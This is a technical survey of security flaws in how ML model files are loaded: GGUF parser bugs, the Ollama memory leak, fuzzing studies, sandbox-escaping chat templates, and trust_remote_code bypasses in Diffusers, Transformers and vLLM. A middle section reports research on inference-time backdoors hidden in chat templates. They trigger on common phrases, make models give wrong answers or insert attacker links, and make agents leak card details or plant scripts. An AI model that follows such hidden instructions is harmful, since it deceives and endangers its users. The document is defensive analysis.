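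The severity scores don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, lists CVE-2026-27940 at 7.8, a point lower than Talos's score in 2024. The two ratings differ only in the attack type assigned to a malicious file, which is network in Talos's rating and local in the later one.

Publication dates can also be misleading. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) appeared in September 2026 but covers only build b5693, from about June 2025, and earlier builds. It describes an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program when it fails. Its score of 7.5 is based on the flaw leaking data without interrupting service, but a failed assertion does roughly the opposite.

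### An unconfirmed advisory

On May 15, 2026, somebody posted six more claims about GGUF readers to oss-security, a public security mailing list. According to the post, *Security Advisory* (2026), its author found the problems and published them on the same day, although the llama.cpp project asks for private reports and 90 days to prepare a fix. The maintainers don't seem to have replied publicly, and none of the claims seems to have a CVE number, so they are weak evidence.

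The advisory also seems to overstate the problem it rates as critical. It says that any alignment of 65,536 or more causes an overflow on 32-bit systems, but rounding a position up to a multiple of 65,536 overflows a 32-bit number only if the position is already close to 4 gigabytes. The advisory's larger example, an alignment of 2³¹, is more plausible, but it also affects only 32-bit systems.

The C++ reader rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but the advisory says that the Python reader has no limit, so a file that declares a false number of dimensions could make it try to read 32 gigabytes. This could be a nuisance for people who inspect or convert files, but the advisory does not present it as a way to run code.

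### The Ollama memory leak

In 2026, a missing check in Ollama let strangers read a server's memory. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, explains it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Ollama can create a new model from an uploaded GGUF file and quantize it in the process. To convert a tensor, Ollama multiplied its dimensions to get the number of values to read, but didn't check that the file contained that many. If the shape was too large, Ollama read past the end of the tensor's data into neighboring memory and saved what it read there as weights in the new model.

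A GGUF parser has to calculate where each tensor ends and compare that with the length of the file, a check that the format's design makes easy to miss. In safetensors, a false shape contradicts the start and end offsets stored next to it in the header.

Ollama is mostly written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read outside a block of memory. But Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers bypass this protection. According to Cyera, Ollama used the package in only one place, which is where the flaw was.

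The leaked memory could contain passwords for online services, instructions given to other models, and other users' conversations. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists version 0.17.1 as the first with a fix. The flaw lets an attacker read memory but not write to it, so it does not by itself let them run code.

The attack depended on two weaknesses being present together. The missing length check alone would do limited harm to someone who downloaded a malicious file and quantized it at home, because the leaked memory would end up in a file on that person's own computer. But Ollama's network interface also required no password, so anyone who could reach the server could upload the file and have Ollama convert it and send the result to another machine.

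An earlier CERT/CC notice, *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (April 2026), describes what appears to be the same problem or a closely related one in version 0.13.5. MITRE's entry for it, *CVE-2026-5757*, lists an out-of-bounds read and missing authentication as separate weaknesses.

The number of servers at risk is unclear. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were reachable from the internet, a figure repeated in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) counted 32,723 using results from the search engine Shodan on July 4, two months after the disclosure. Different methods may explain much of the gap, and some owners may have taken their servers offline. Neither figure shows how many servers ran a vulnerable version.

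The sources also disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Cyera says it does. According to OSV, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default, but many people use a documented setting to allow connections from other machines.

Users also had little warning that the update was urgent. Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, and Ollama shared a fix on February 25. The next day, the researcher warned that people might not hurry to install an update that wasn't marked as a security fix. The flaw had no public CVE entry until May.

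### Twelve million inputs without a crash

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested how llama.cpp handles malformed GGUF files. They used AFL++, a fuzzer that alters valid files and tracks which parts of the program each new file reaches. When a file reaches new code, AFL++ keeps it and alters it further. The researchers ran it for 24 hours and tried more than 12 million inputs, or about 140 per second. The GGUF reader never crashed, and no malformed file got as far as setting up a model.

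They also made 101 malformed files by hand. Eighty tested the C++ reader's checks, and 21 had faults such as false dimensions or lengths in the header. llama.cpp rejected these too.

The result suggests that the reader has fewer simple bugs than it did in 2024. In the code that Databricks examined, 47 out of 48 random 64-bit values for the number of metadata entries would have caused an overflow. Most would have wrapped round to a size too large to allocate, probably crashing the reader. A day of fuzzing should be more than enough to find a bug like that.

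The study tested newer software, so its results do not contradict the vulnerabilities disclosed earlier in 2026. Its llama.cpp commit could run Google's Gemma 4, which suggests that the commit already included the fix for CVE-2026-27940. The study used Ollama 0.20.5, well after the fix in 0.17.1. The researchers used Ollama to study stored prompts and network traffic, and did not fuzz the Go code that had leaked memory.

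They also do not report how much of the reader's code the 12 million inputs reached. No malformed file got past the reader, so the fuzzing cannot have tested how later code handles bad values. The vocabulary overflow of June 2025 was in that later code.

The researchers used two tools to catch errors that might not crash the program. AddressSanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory outside a block, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined. Those standards define unsigned wraparound, so UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer doesn't report it by default. Most of llama.cpp's overflows were unsigned, and the tools would detect one only if the program then misused memory during the test.

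### Why random trials miss crafted files

If the trials were independent, zero crashes in 12 million trials would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in four million such inputs crash the reader. This bound applies to files that the fuzzer tends to produce, but an attacker needs only one file and can design it after reading the source code.

If a random change gives the first tensor in the two-tensor file from July 2025 a different size, the file fails the next check unless the second tensor's eight-byte offset also changes to the one matching value out of 2⁶⁴. The chance of guessing that value in 12 million blind attempts is less than one in a trillion, but a person who understands the check can calculate the value in seconds. AFL++ has an optional mode that copies values from the comparisons a program makes, which would improve the odds considerably.

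What a fuzzer finds also depends on its starting files. Flipping one bit turns a dimension of 1 into 2⁴² + 1, so a fuzzer that started with a tensor of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1 might well produce the example in the March 2026 advisory. It might still not trigger a crash, because the overflow causes damage when the program uses the tensor, and a test that only parses the file never uses it.

Ibrahim and colleagues limit their conclusion to the files, software and method they tested, and write that undiscovered vulnerabilities may exist elsewhere.

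Crucible fuzzes GGUF parsers by parsing a valid file into its parts, changing particular values and writing the parts back as a file. For example, it can choose dimensions whose product overflows or make the tensor count differ from the number of tensor descriptions. About 70 percent of its changes affect the metadata and the tensor descriptions, where its developers expect most bugs.

Crucible argues that ordinary fuzzers waste most of their time on files that fail GGUF's four-byte signature check. This is probably exaggerated for a fuzzer that starts from valid files, since most small changes leave those four bytes alone. Fuzzers do waste time on files that are rejected because values that must agree with each other don't. Crucible also notes that skilled people found the known GGUF flaws through manual audits.

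### Continuous fuzzing of llama.cpp

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software, including llama.cpp. Unlike the September study, it publishes how much code its tests reach. Fuzz Introspector (2026), its coverage report for April 12, lists six fuzzing programs for llama.cpp. Two load models, and the other four test things like grammars, templates and running a model.

Each of the two model-loading programs had executed only 56 of the 1,103 functions it could in principle reach. One obstacle blocked almost all of the remaining code, including 7,449 of the 7,681 places in one program where one function could call another. The program that runs a model had executed more, 232 of 1,521 functions. The three programs had covered only 87 of the 1,942 lines in the function that reads a model's settings.

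These numbers probably make the coverage look somewhat worse than it is, because the tool estimates which functions are reachable and a test that loads a file doesn't need to run code for every model architecture. Still, fuzzing cannot find bugs in code it never runs, so by April 2026 continuous fuzzing had provided little evidence about most of the code that loads a GGUF model.

### What llama.cpp's maintainers advise

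llama.cpp's *Security Policy* says to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment", such as a container or virtual machine. Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over the parser, so it helps even against undiscovered bugs. The policy also advises people who can't isolate a model to compare the file's hash with a known good value, which, like a signature, protects only against replacement of the file.

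The policy is less clear about whether a bug that needs a malicious file counts as a vulnerability. It covers the directories that contain the GGUF readers but excludes every topic in its advice on secure use, including untrusted models. In January 2026, *security* (ngxson, 2026) narrowed the definition of a vulnerability. But the maintainers published the tensor-size advisory two months later, so in practice they still treat memory errors in the GGUF reader as security flaws.

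*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes Cyera's audit of llama.cpp, which covered GGUF metadata, the Android interface and the network server. The audit produced ten CVE entries, but the most serious flaws were in the server, not the file reader. Volunteers handle the reports, and the maintainers closed several without a fix. Five of the ten flaws were still present on June 1, 2026.

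Tokarev and Itach name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the programs built on llama.cpp. Even after a bug in llama.cpp's GGUF reader is fixed, people who use such a program may keep running the old reader until the program's developers adopt the new version and users install the update.

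## Chat templates as programs inside model files

An attacker needs a bug in the GGUF reader to run code through a malformed tensor or setting. A chat template, however, is a program that the application is supposed to run every time the model replies.

A malicious template can run code on the computer if the software that interprets templates is too permissive. Even if that software has no flaw, the template can add instructions to the model's input that the user never sees.

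### How a template builds the model's input

A language model continues a piece of text. To teach it to chat, developers train it on conversations in which special markers show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. These markers differ between models, and the wrong ones make a model perform much worse, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

Jinja puts commands such as loops and conditions between percent signs, and values to insert between double braces. A minimal template looks like this:

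```
{% for message in messages %}{{ opening[message.role] }}{{ message.content }}{{ closing }}{% endfor %}{{ opening.assistant }}
```

Here "opening" and "closing" stand for the model's markers, which a real template spells out. Hugging Face gives an example with two messages. One is a system message, which sets the model's general behavior, and the other is a question from the user. The template joins them into a single text:

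| Part of the text, in order | Source |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a system message | Template |
| An instruction to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate | First message |
| Marker that ends a message | Template |
| Marker that opens a user message | Template |
| "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" | Second message |
| Marker that ends a message | Template |
| Marker that opens the assistant's reply | Template |

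Without the last marker, the model might continue the user's question instead of answering it.

Ordinary templates also add words that nobody in the conversation wrote. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page for its training library TRL, shows the template for Alibaba's Qwen2 model. If a conversation has no system message, this template inserts one that describes the model as a helpful assistant.

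GGUF stores the chat template in its metadata. Models with safetensors weights store it in a separate file, chat_template.jinja, or in a field of tokenizer_config.json. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* advises developers to use only one of these two places to avoid confusion. Using safetensors doesn't protect against malicious templates, although a separate text file is easier to inspect than an entry inside a GGUF file of several gigabytes.

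### How a template can run code in Python

The standard Jinja engine is a Python library, and its templates can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods, for example to remove spaces from the ends of a message. But Python objects also have internal attributes, which link an object to its class and a function to the global variables of the module that defines it. In an unrestricted engine, a template can follow these links from a harmless object to a function that runs operating-system commands, which gives it the same power as a malicious pickle.

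Jinja also offers a sandboxed engine, which checks each attribute and call and raises an error if a template tries to use Python's internals. A stricter version also prevents templates from changing the lists and dictionaries they receive. Ordinary templates still run because loops, conditions and text functions work as before. The sandbox does not limit running time, so a malicious template could still keep a processor busy. Jinja's developers fixed flaws that let templates escape the sandbox in versions 3.1.5 (December 2024) and 3.1.6 (March 2025).

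The best-known case of an unrestricted engine is CVE-2024-34359, which Patrick Peng found in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package read the template from a GGUF file and ran it without a sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response center, lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 contains the fix. According to CIRCL, the package parsed the template and then ran it when building a prompt, so the attack worked only if the victim loaded the model and started a conversation.

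The same mistake appeared two years later in the model-serving program SGLang. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in its reranking endpoint, the network address to which applications send documents for sorting by relevance to a query. The attack that CERT/CC describes works as follows:

1. An attacker publishes a GGUF file with a malicious template. The template includes a phrase that makes SGLang treat the model as a Qwen3 reranker.
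2. The victim downloads the file and loads it in SGLang.
3. Somebody sends a request to the reranking endpoint. SGLang runs the template in an unrestricted engine, and the attacker's code runs on the server.

An ordinary user can send the request, so the attacker doesn't need access to the server. The flaw also doesn't seem to depend on GGUF, since the unsafe step is running the template, wherever SGLang got it.

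Stuart Beck found the flaw, and CERT/CC published it on April 20, 2026. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, SGLang merged a fix on April 29 that switches the endpoint to the stricter sandbox, and version 0.5.11 is the first to include it. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record, has linked to the change since that day. CERT/CC's note, last updated on April 27, predates the fix and lists no patch and no reply from SGLang's maintainers.

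The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, which assumes that the attack requires no action from the victim. But somebody has to load the malicious model, and counting that would reduce the score to 8.8. The Hacker News (2026) reports that vLLM's developers fixed a related but less severe flaw in late 2025. A program may run templates in several places, and one unrestricted engine is enough for an attack.

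### Why C++ engines resist this attack

llama.cpp runs templates in its own C++ engine. The values in a template can be numbers, text, true or false, lists, simple objects or empty, according to llama.cpp's documentation. None of these has a link to a Python class or module, because no Python interpreter is involved. A template can call only the functions that the developers have built into the engine, so it can't reach the operating system by following attributes.

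llama.cpp previously used another C++ engine, minja, as did Jan and GPT4All. Its developer, ochafik, in *minja.hpp*, writes that minja does not access files or the web and only turns a template and its input into text. But ochafik also warns that a malicious template could trigger bugs in minja to steal chat data, and that minja has only limited fuzz tests. An application can also weaken this protection by giving templates extra functions of its own.

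C++ engines thus block the easy attack, but memory errors are still possible. The protection also depends on which engine runs the template. llama-cpp-python was vulnerable because it ran the model with llama.cpp but the template with Python.

### Instructions the user never sees

A chat template can manipulate a model without running code outside the template engine. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, which sells AI security software, demonstrated this in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a GGUF file with the original weights of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and an altered template. The model answered most requests normally, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added a hidden instruction and the model put a malicious script in the page.

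Users who checked the template on Hugging Face's hub could still have missed a malicious template. A repository often contains several GGUF files at different quantization levels, but the hub's page displayed only the template from the first. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in the others. LM Studio's model browser did not display templates at all.

Pillar reported this to both companies in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the page displays templates, not a vulnerability, but that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Users still had to find the problem themselves, with tools that made it hard to see.

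Fogel's claim that the attack bypasses "all existing security controls" is too strong. A filter on the user's message misses text that the template adds later, but a filter on the model's output could still find a malicious script in a web page.

### Tests on 18 models

Pillar then worked with Fujitsu Research of Europe to find out whether the attack works on other models. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The altered templates check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the text, ahead of any system message from the operator. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

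The researchers tested each model under four conditions, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. This separates the effect of the hidden instruction from any effect of the phrase itself. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and each model answered 500 questions per condition. In another, it was to include a link to an address the attacker controls. The researchers tried a visible link, a link in a hidden comment and an encoded link, with 200 requests for each of the first two and 100 for the third.

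| Measure, averaged over 18 models | Trigger phrase | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | "please answer precisely" | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with a visible link | "include references if relevant" | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with a link in a hidden comment | "include references if relevant" | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with an encoded link | "include references if relevant" | 0% | 67% |

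The trigger phrases are things people might naturally write, so an attacker doesn't have to contact the victim again after publishing the file. The wrong answers were also hard to notice. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, a model with the original template correctly mentioned the priesthood, but with the triggered template it said the father wanted Tesla to be a doctor.

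Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers once triggered. Accuracy fell to 19.2 percent for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and to 0.2 percent for the largest (70 billion). Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, though they acknowledge that their study does not establish the cause. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly.

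The exact accuracy figures deserve some caution, because the scoring must have been looser than Fogel and colleagues describe. They say they counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer after minor clean-up. But they asked for full sentences, while the reference answers are short phrases, so almost no answer could have passed that test. This is unlikely to change the overall result, because accuracy fell so far.

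The attack had little effect on ordinary use. Adding the trigger phrase to the original template, or using the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and by at most 6 points for any model. No model produced the attacker's link in these conditions. Somebody who tests a downloaded model with a few questions would therefore see nothing wrong unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

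The researchers repeated both tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. In all 12 combinations, accuracy with the trigger was below 10 percent. The share of replies with the attacker's link varied more. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 54.5 percent in Ollama to 67 percent in vLLM, counting all three kinds of link together. The attack works in all four engines because each builds the same text from the template before running the model.

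*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a template inserts a hidden instruction into the system prompt of a model that classifies text.

### Agents with altered templates

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a program that uses tools to carry out tasks. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on checkout pages. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and test card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In five trials, the phrase "make it production ready" caused the coding agent OpenHands to put an attacker's script into the web application it was building.

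In the shopping trial, the researchers passed the altered template to llama.cpp's server as a separate file, according to their setup notes. The trial therefore shows what the hidden instruction does, but not that the server would read it from a GGUF file. The tests on 18 models are stronger evidence for that step.

Fogel and colleagues also ran three models through AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. With the trigger, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9 percent and Qwen3-8B in 19.2 percent. Without it, the rate was at most 0.8 percent. The comparison between models favors Qwen, because only the hidden instructions for Mistral and GPT-OSS included ready-made details for the tool call.

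Defenses against prompt injection mostly failed because they are designed to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, and an altered template puts its instruction among the trusted ones. In a second set of tasks, one defense reduced the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83 to 36.2 percent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

### Searching public files for malicious templates

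Fogel and colleagues uploaded GGUF files with altered chat templates to Hugging Face and later removed them. The hub's scanners, which look for malware, dangerous pickles and similar threats, raised no warning because the templates contained only ordinary Jinja commands.

In January 2026, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk searched for malicious chat templates in GGUF models on the hub. Hodgkinson reports in *Trust at Inference Time* collecting metadata from about 156,000 models by downloading only about the first 20 megabytes of each file. After duplicates were removed, roughly 50 templates remained to inspect, and Hodgkinson found none that were malicious.

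This is some evidence that hidden instructions were rare at the time, but the survey probably missed many templates. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) counts about 2,600 models with distinct templates on the hub in the same month. Hodgkinson mentions about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model, whereas in April Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, or 10 per repository. If the survey read only one or two files from most repositories, it could have missed malicious templates in the others, where Fogel showed that an attacker could hide them. The survey also came ten months before malware was discovered in GGUF files on the hub in November 2026.

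### Remedies for each danger

| Remedy | Running code on the computer | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Run templates in a sandbox | Prevents it, unless the sandbox has a flaw | No effect |
| Show the template to the user | Helps if the user recognizes the attack | Helps if the user recognizes the attack |
| Compare it with the original publisher's template | Reveals an attack that somebody added later | Reveals an attack that somebody added later |
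| Supply a trusted template | Prevents it if the program never runs the one in the file | Removes them |

Sandboxing should be the default because it adds almost no overhead and ordinary templates don't need the features it blocks. It cannot stop a template from adding hidden instructions to the prompt, because templates are meant to insert text. A version of llama-cpp-python with the 2024 fix would still run every altered template that Fogel and colleagues made.

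Showing the template helps only if the user sees the one in the file they will run and can understand it. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, and legitimate templates also contain many conditions. For example, Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Qwen-3's template inserts an empty reasoning block when a user has turned reasoning off. Displaying the final text instead doesn't solve this, since that text looks normal until the trigger appears.

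A scanner could automate part of the template review. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that add a system instruction when the user's message contains a particular phrase. They say this would have caught the altered files in their study, but that an attacker could disguise the phrase or split up the check for it.

Comparing a template with the original is more reliable because it shows every added line, even if the attacker has disguised the line's purpose. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that extracts and compares the templates in two GGUF files. Model developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave others to make the GGUF files, so the user may have to get the original template from the developer's repository. The comparison doesn't help if the developer is the attacker.

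Many differences are also harmless. Companies add their own system prompts, and people who convert models adapt templates to particular programs. Hodgkinson found that the mismatches in the Splunk survey generally had explanations like these. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider a simple comparison impractical for a whole hub. The comparison is still useful for one person checking one model, because reading a few changed lines is much easier than reading the whole template.

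Of these remedies, only supplying a template deals with both dangers without requiring the user to spot an attack. In the Transformers library, a user can replace a model's template by setting one attribute, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*. With llama.cpp's server, a user can supply a trusted template through the same option that Fogel and colleagues used to supply a malicious one. The new template has to use the markers the model was trained with, and models that call tools or process images often need a more complicated template. For most people, the best choice is probably the original developer's template, if they trust that developer. They also have to make sure that the program doesn't run the file's template elsewhere, such as in a reranking endpoint.

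## Code and configuration files that travel beside the weights

A chat template runs inside an engine that can restrict it. A model also needs code that defines its layers, and in most Hugging Face models that code is ordinary Python that runs with all the user's permissions. This code usually comes from an installed library but sometimes from the model's own repository, even if all the weights are in safetensors.

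### What the tensors leave out

A safetensors file does not describe what to do with its tensors. A table of 768 rows and 768 columns could belong at many points in a model, and the result depends on which operations come before and after it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* calls the skeleton of layers and operations the architecture, and a set of weights for it a checkpoint. BERT, an older language model, is an architecture, and "google-bert/bert-base-uncased" is one of its checkpoints. A user can load the same Llama 2 checkpoint into one class to generate text or into another to classify it.

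Hugging Face's Transformers library, like llama.cpp, has built-in code for many architectures, but it can also download others along with the weights.

### A Hugging Face load from start to finish

A user loads a model by calling a function named `from_pretrained` with the name of a repository. The library then works through five steps.

| Step | What the repository supplies | Can it choose the code that runs? |
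|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the configuration | config.json | Not yet |
| 2. Choose a model class | The "model_type" entry, such as "llama" | Only from classes in the installed library |
| 3. Fetch custom code, if the configuration names any | An "auto_map" entry and Python files | Yes, any Python code, if the user permits it |
| 4. Build the empty model | Number of layers, sizes and other settings | Only from options that the class offers |
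| 5. Fill in the tensors | The weight files, with an index if there are several | No with safetensors, but possibly with pickle |

These are the intended limits, and several of the flaws described below broke them at steps 2 to 4.

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* uses a custom version of ResNet, an image-recognition architecture, as an example. The developer writes one Python file for the configuration and another for the layers, and uploads both with the weights. An `auto_map` entry in `config.json` links a general class, such as `AutoModel`, to the developer's own class. The entry can begin with a repository name, so the code may come from a different repository than the weights.

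Once the user gives permission, the library downloads the Python file and imports it, which runs the file's top-level code before the library loads any tensors. Code in the custom class also runs when the library builds the model and each time the model processes an input.

### What trust_remote_code guards

The permission in step 3 is the trust_remote_code setting. If a model needs custom code and the setting is off, as it is by default, loading stops with an error. The error message contains a link to the code for inspection and instructions for turning the setting on. Following the instructions is quicker than inspecting the code.

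Turning the setting on permits everything Python can do, but many developers don't realize this. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 612 discussions about the setting and its counterpart in PyTorch Hub. Many users thought it only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the repository.

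Models with new architectures require this permission because the installed library does not yet contain their code. Researchers who invent a new way of encoding word positions, for example, have to supply the code that applies it. Without this custom code, users would have to write the architecture themselves or wait for a new version of the library. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, as their example of a repository with custom code.

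One study found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. The share was higher on two other model hubs, at 3.2 percent on OpenCSG and 4.65 percent on ModelScope. About 64 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, then fell to 1,258 by August.

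The 1.74 percent figure only roughly measures how often users have to turn the setting on. Siddiq and colleagues counted any repository with a custom-code tag or a Python file with one of several typical names, and some of those models may load without the file. They also counted repositories rather than downloads, so a popular model like DeepSeek-R1 counts the same as an unused one.

### How Diffusers checked one thing and loaded another

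Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Such a model is usually a pipeline of several parts, and a repository can supply custom code for the pipeline. *FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, describes how a repository could run this code without the user's permission.

The function that downloaded a model also enforced trust_remote_code. It fetched the configuration, checked whether the repository called for custom code, and then fetched the remaining files in a separate request. The loader later reread the configuration, this time from the downloaded copy, and ran any custom code named there without repeating the check.

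In CVE-2026-45804, an attacker uses the gap between the two requests:

1. The victim's computer fetches a harmless configuration, which passes the check.
2. The attacker changes the repository so that its configuration names custom code.
3. The victim's computer fetches the rest of the repository, including the new configuration and the code.
4. The loader reads the new configuration and runs the code.

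In Zafran's local tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. If people start 100,000 fresh downloads of a model each day, spread evenly, then on average 0.35 of them are in the gap at any moment, so the attacker gains about one victim for every three changes to the repository. With 100 downloads a day, gaining one victim would take about 2,900 changes. Anyone who starts a download after the change gets the usual error about custom code, so the attacker has to restore the old version quickly to avoid being noticed. The attack also fails if the victim already has all the files.

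Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* records a flaw that did not depend on timing. The loader looked for a file named after the requested custom pipeline, with ".py" added. If the user had not requested one, the name was Python's empty value, None, so the loader looked for "None.py". The check handled the empty value correctly and ignored the file. An attacker only had to put a file with that name in the repository, and could include a copy of the normal pipeline class in it so that the model worked as expected.

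A third entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three more ways around the check. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), they were as follows:

- A user loaded a model from one repository and its pipeline from another, and Diffusers looked for custom code in the wrong one.
- A user loaded a model from a local folder and its pipeline from the hub. Diffusers skipped the download function and therefore the check inside it.
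- A user loaded a local folder that contained custom code for one of the model's parts, and Diffusers again skipped the check.

The first two require the user to name the attacker's repository as the pipeline's source. The third is more worrying because it could catch a cautious person who had downloaded a repository to load it offline.

Only CVE-2026-45804 results from the two separate requests, although Zaban and Shani trace all of these flaws to them. In the others, the check examined the wrong repository, missed a file name, or never ran. In every case, the check was separate from the code it was meant to control. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, fixes all of the flaws by moving the check into the function that loads every piece of custom code.

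Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers, which exists only when a user has turned on trust_remote_code. The library records the repository's exact version when it reads the configuration, but sometimes does not use that version when it fetches the code. The owner of a trusted repository, or someone who had taken over the owner's account, could swap in malicious code between the two steps. Transformers prints a warning that the code is new and that the user should check it, but runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

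### A Transformers setting that downloaded code

In June 2026, Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* described a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a single line of config.json trigger code execution.

When Transformers read a configuration, it copied every entry into an object in memory, including entries meant only for the library's internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for attention, the operation in which a language model relates each word to the others. From March 2025, Transformers could download faster attention code, called kernels, from the hub. If the entry had the form "owner/name", the library treated it as a kernel repository, downloaded the Python package there and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

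An attacker could therefore publish a normal Llama model with safetensors weights, add this entry to its configuration, and put the malicious code in a separate repository. Someone inspecting the model's repository would find no Python files. The developers' code removed the internal entry when saving a configuration, but when loading one it overwrote only a similar public entry and left the internal one in place.

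The attack worked only if the victim had installed an optional package, also called kernels. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of the kernels package. The smaller number better indicates how many installations were exposed, although neither is a count of people. Pluto Security argues that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk" because the package is common on GPU servers, which often hold valuable passwords. The requirement probably both reduced the risk and concentrated it on those servers.

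Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, while GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the August 2025 change that introduced the flaw.

Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, ignores the internal entry and one similar entry. It also requires trust_remote_code for kernels outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, because the developers may not have thought of every dangerous entry.

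Hugging Face fixed the flaw ten days after the report, but the release notes mentioned it only in a line about kernels, and the CVE entry appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23 percent of weekly Transformers downloads were still vulnerable versions.

Another flaw in Transformers let a model's configuration file grant permission to run remote code. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how the code for LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images, read the value of trust_remote_code from the repository's config.json and used it when loading another model inside the first. An attacker could set the value to true, which overrode the user's refusal. Transformers 5.5.0 fixes the flaw.

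### vLLM's three bypasses

The model-serving program vLLM also lets its operator refuse custom code, but three flaws disclosed between December 2025 and March 2026 made it run that code anyway.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448*, vLLM followed an auto_map entry to a second repository and ran the code there, so an attacker could put only harmless files in the repository the operator saw. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.11.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* records that vLLM also ran auto_map code while choosing a model class, without checking the trust_remote_code setting. This happened when the server started, so an attacker didn't need to send it a request. The developers fixed this flaw in version 0.14.0.

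After both fixes, vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5 models still contained two files that set trust_remote_code to true when loading part of the model, regardless of the operator's setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists 0.18.0 as the first version without the problem.

Each part of a program that loads something has to receive and apply the user's choice about whether to run custom code, so a single forgotten or overwritten value is enough to undo a refusal. The Diffusers fix is better than correcting each part separately because all custom code must pass one check.

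### Research libraries that call whatever the configuration names

Unit 42 found the same mistake in three libraries, including FlexTok, where safetensors metadata could make the configuration tool Hydra run code.

Uni2TS, a Salesforce library for forecasting time series, uses only safetensors for its weights. But its config.json contained the name of a harmless class, which an attacker could replace with the name of Python's function for running code. Salesforce fixed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-22584, in July 2025.

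NVIDIA's NeMo library packs a model's weights and configuration into one archive. A flaw in the library, CVE-2025-23304, affected archives with PyTorch weights. Unit 42 notes that PyTorch's own restrictions on pickle should have blocked an attack through those weights. An attacker could get around those restrictions by using the configuration instead. The flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the format in January 2026.

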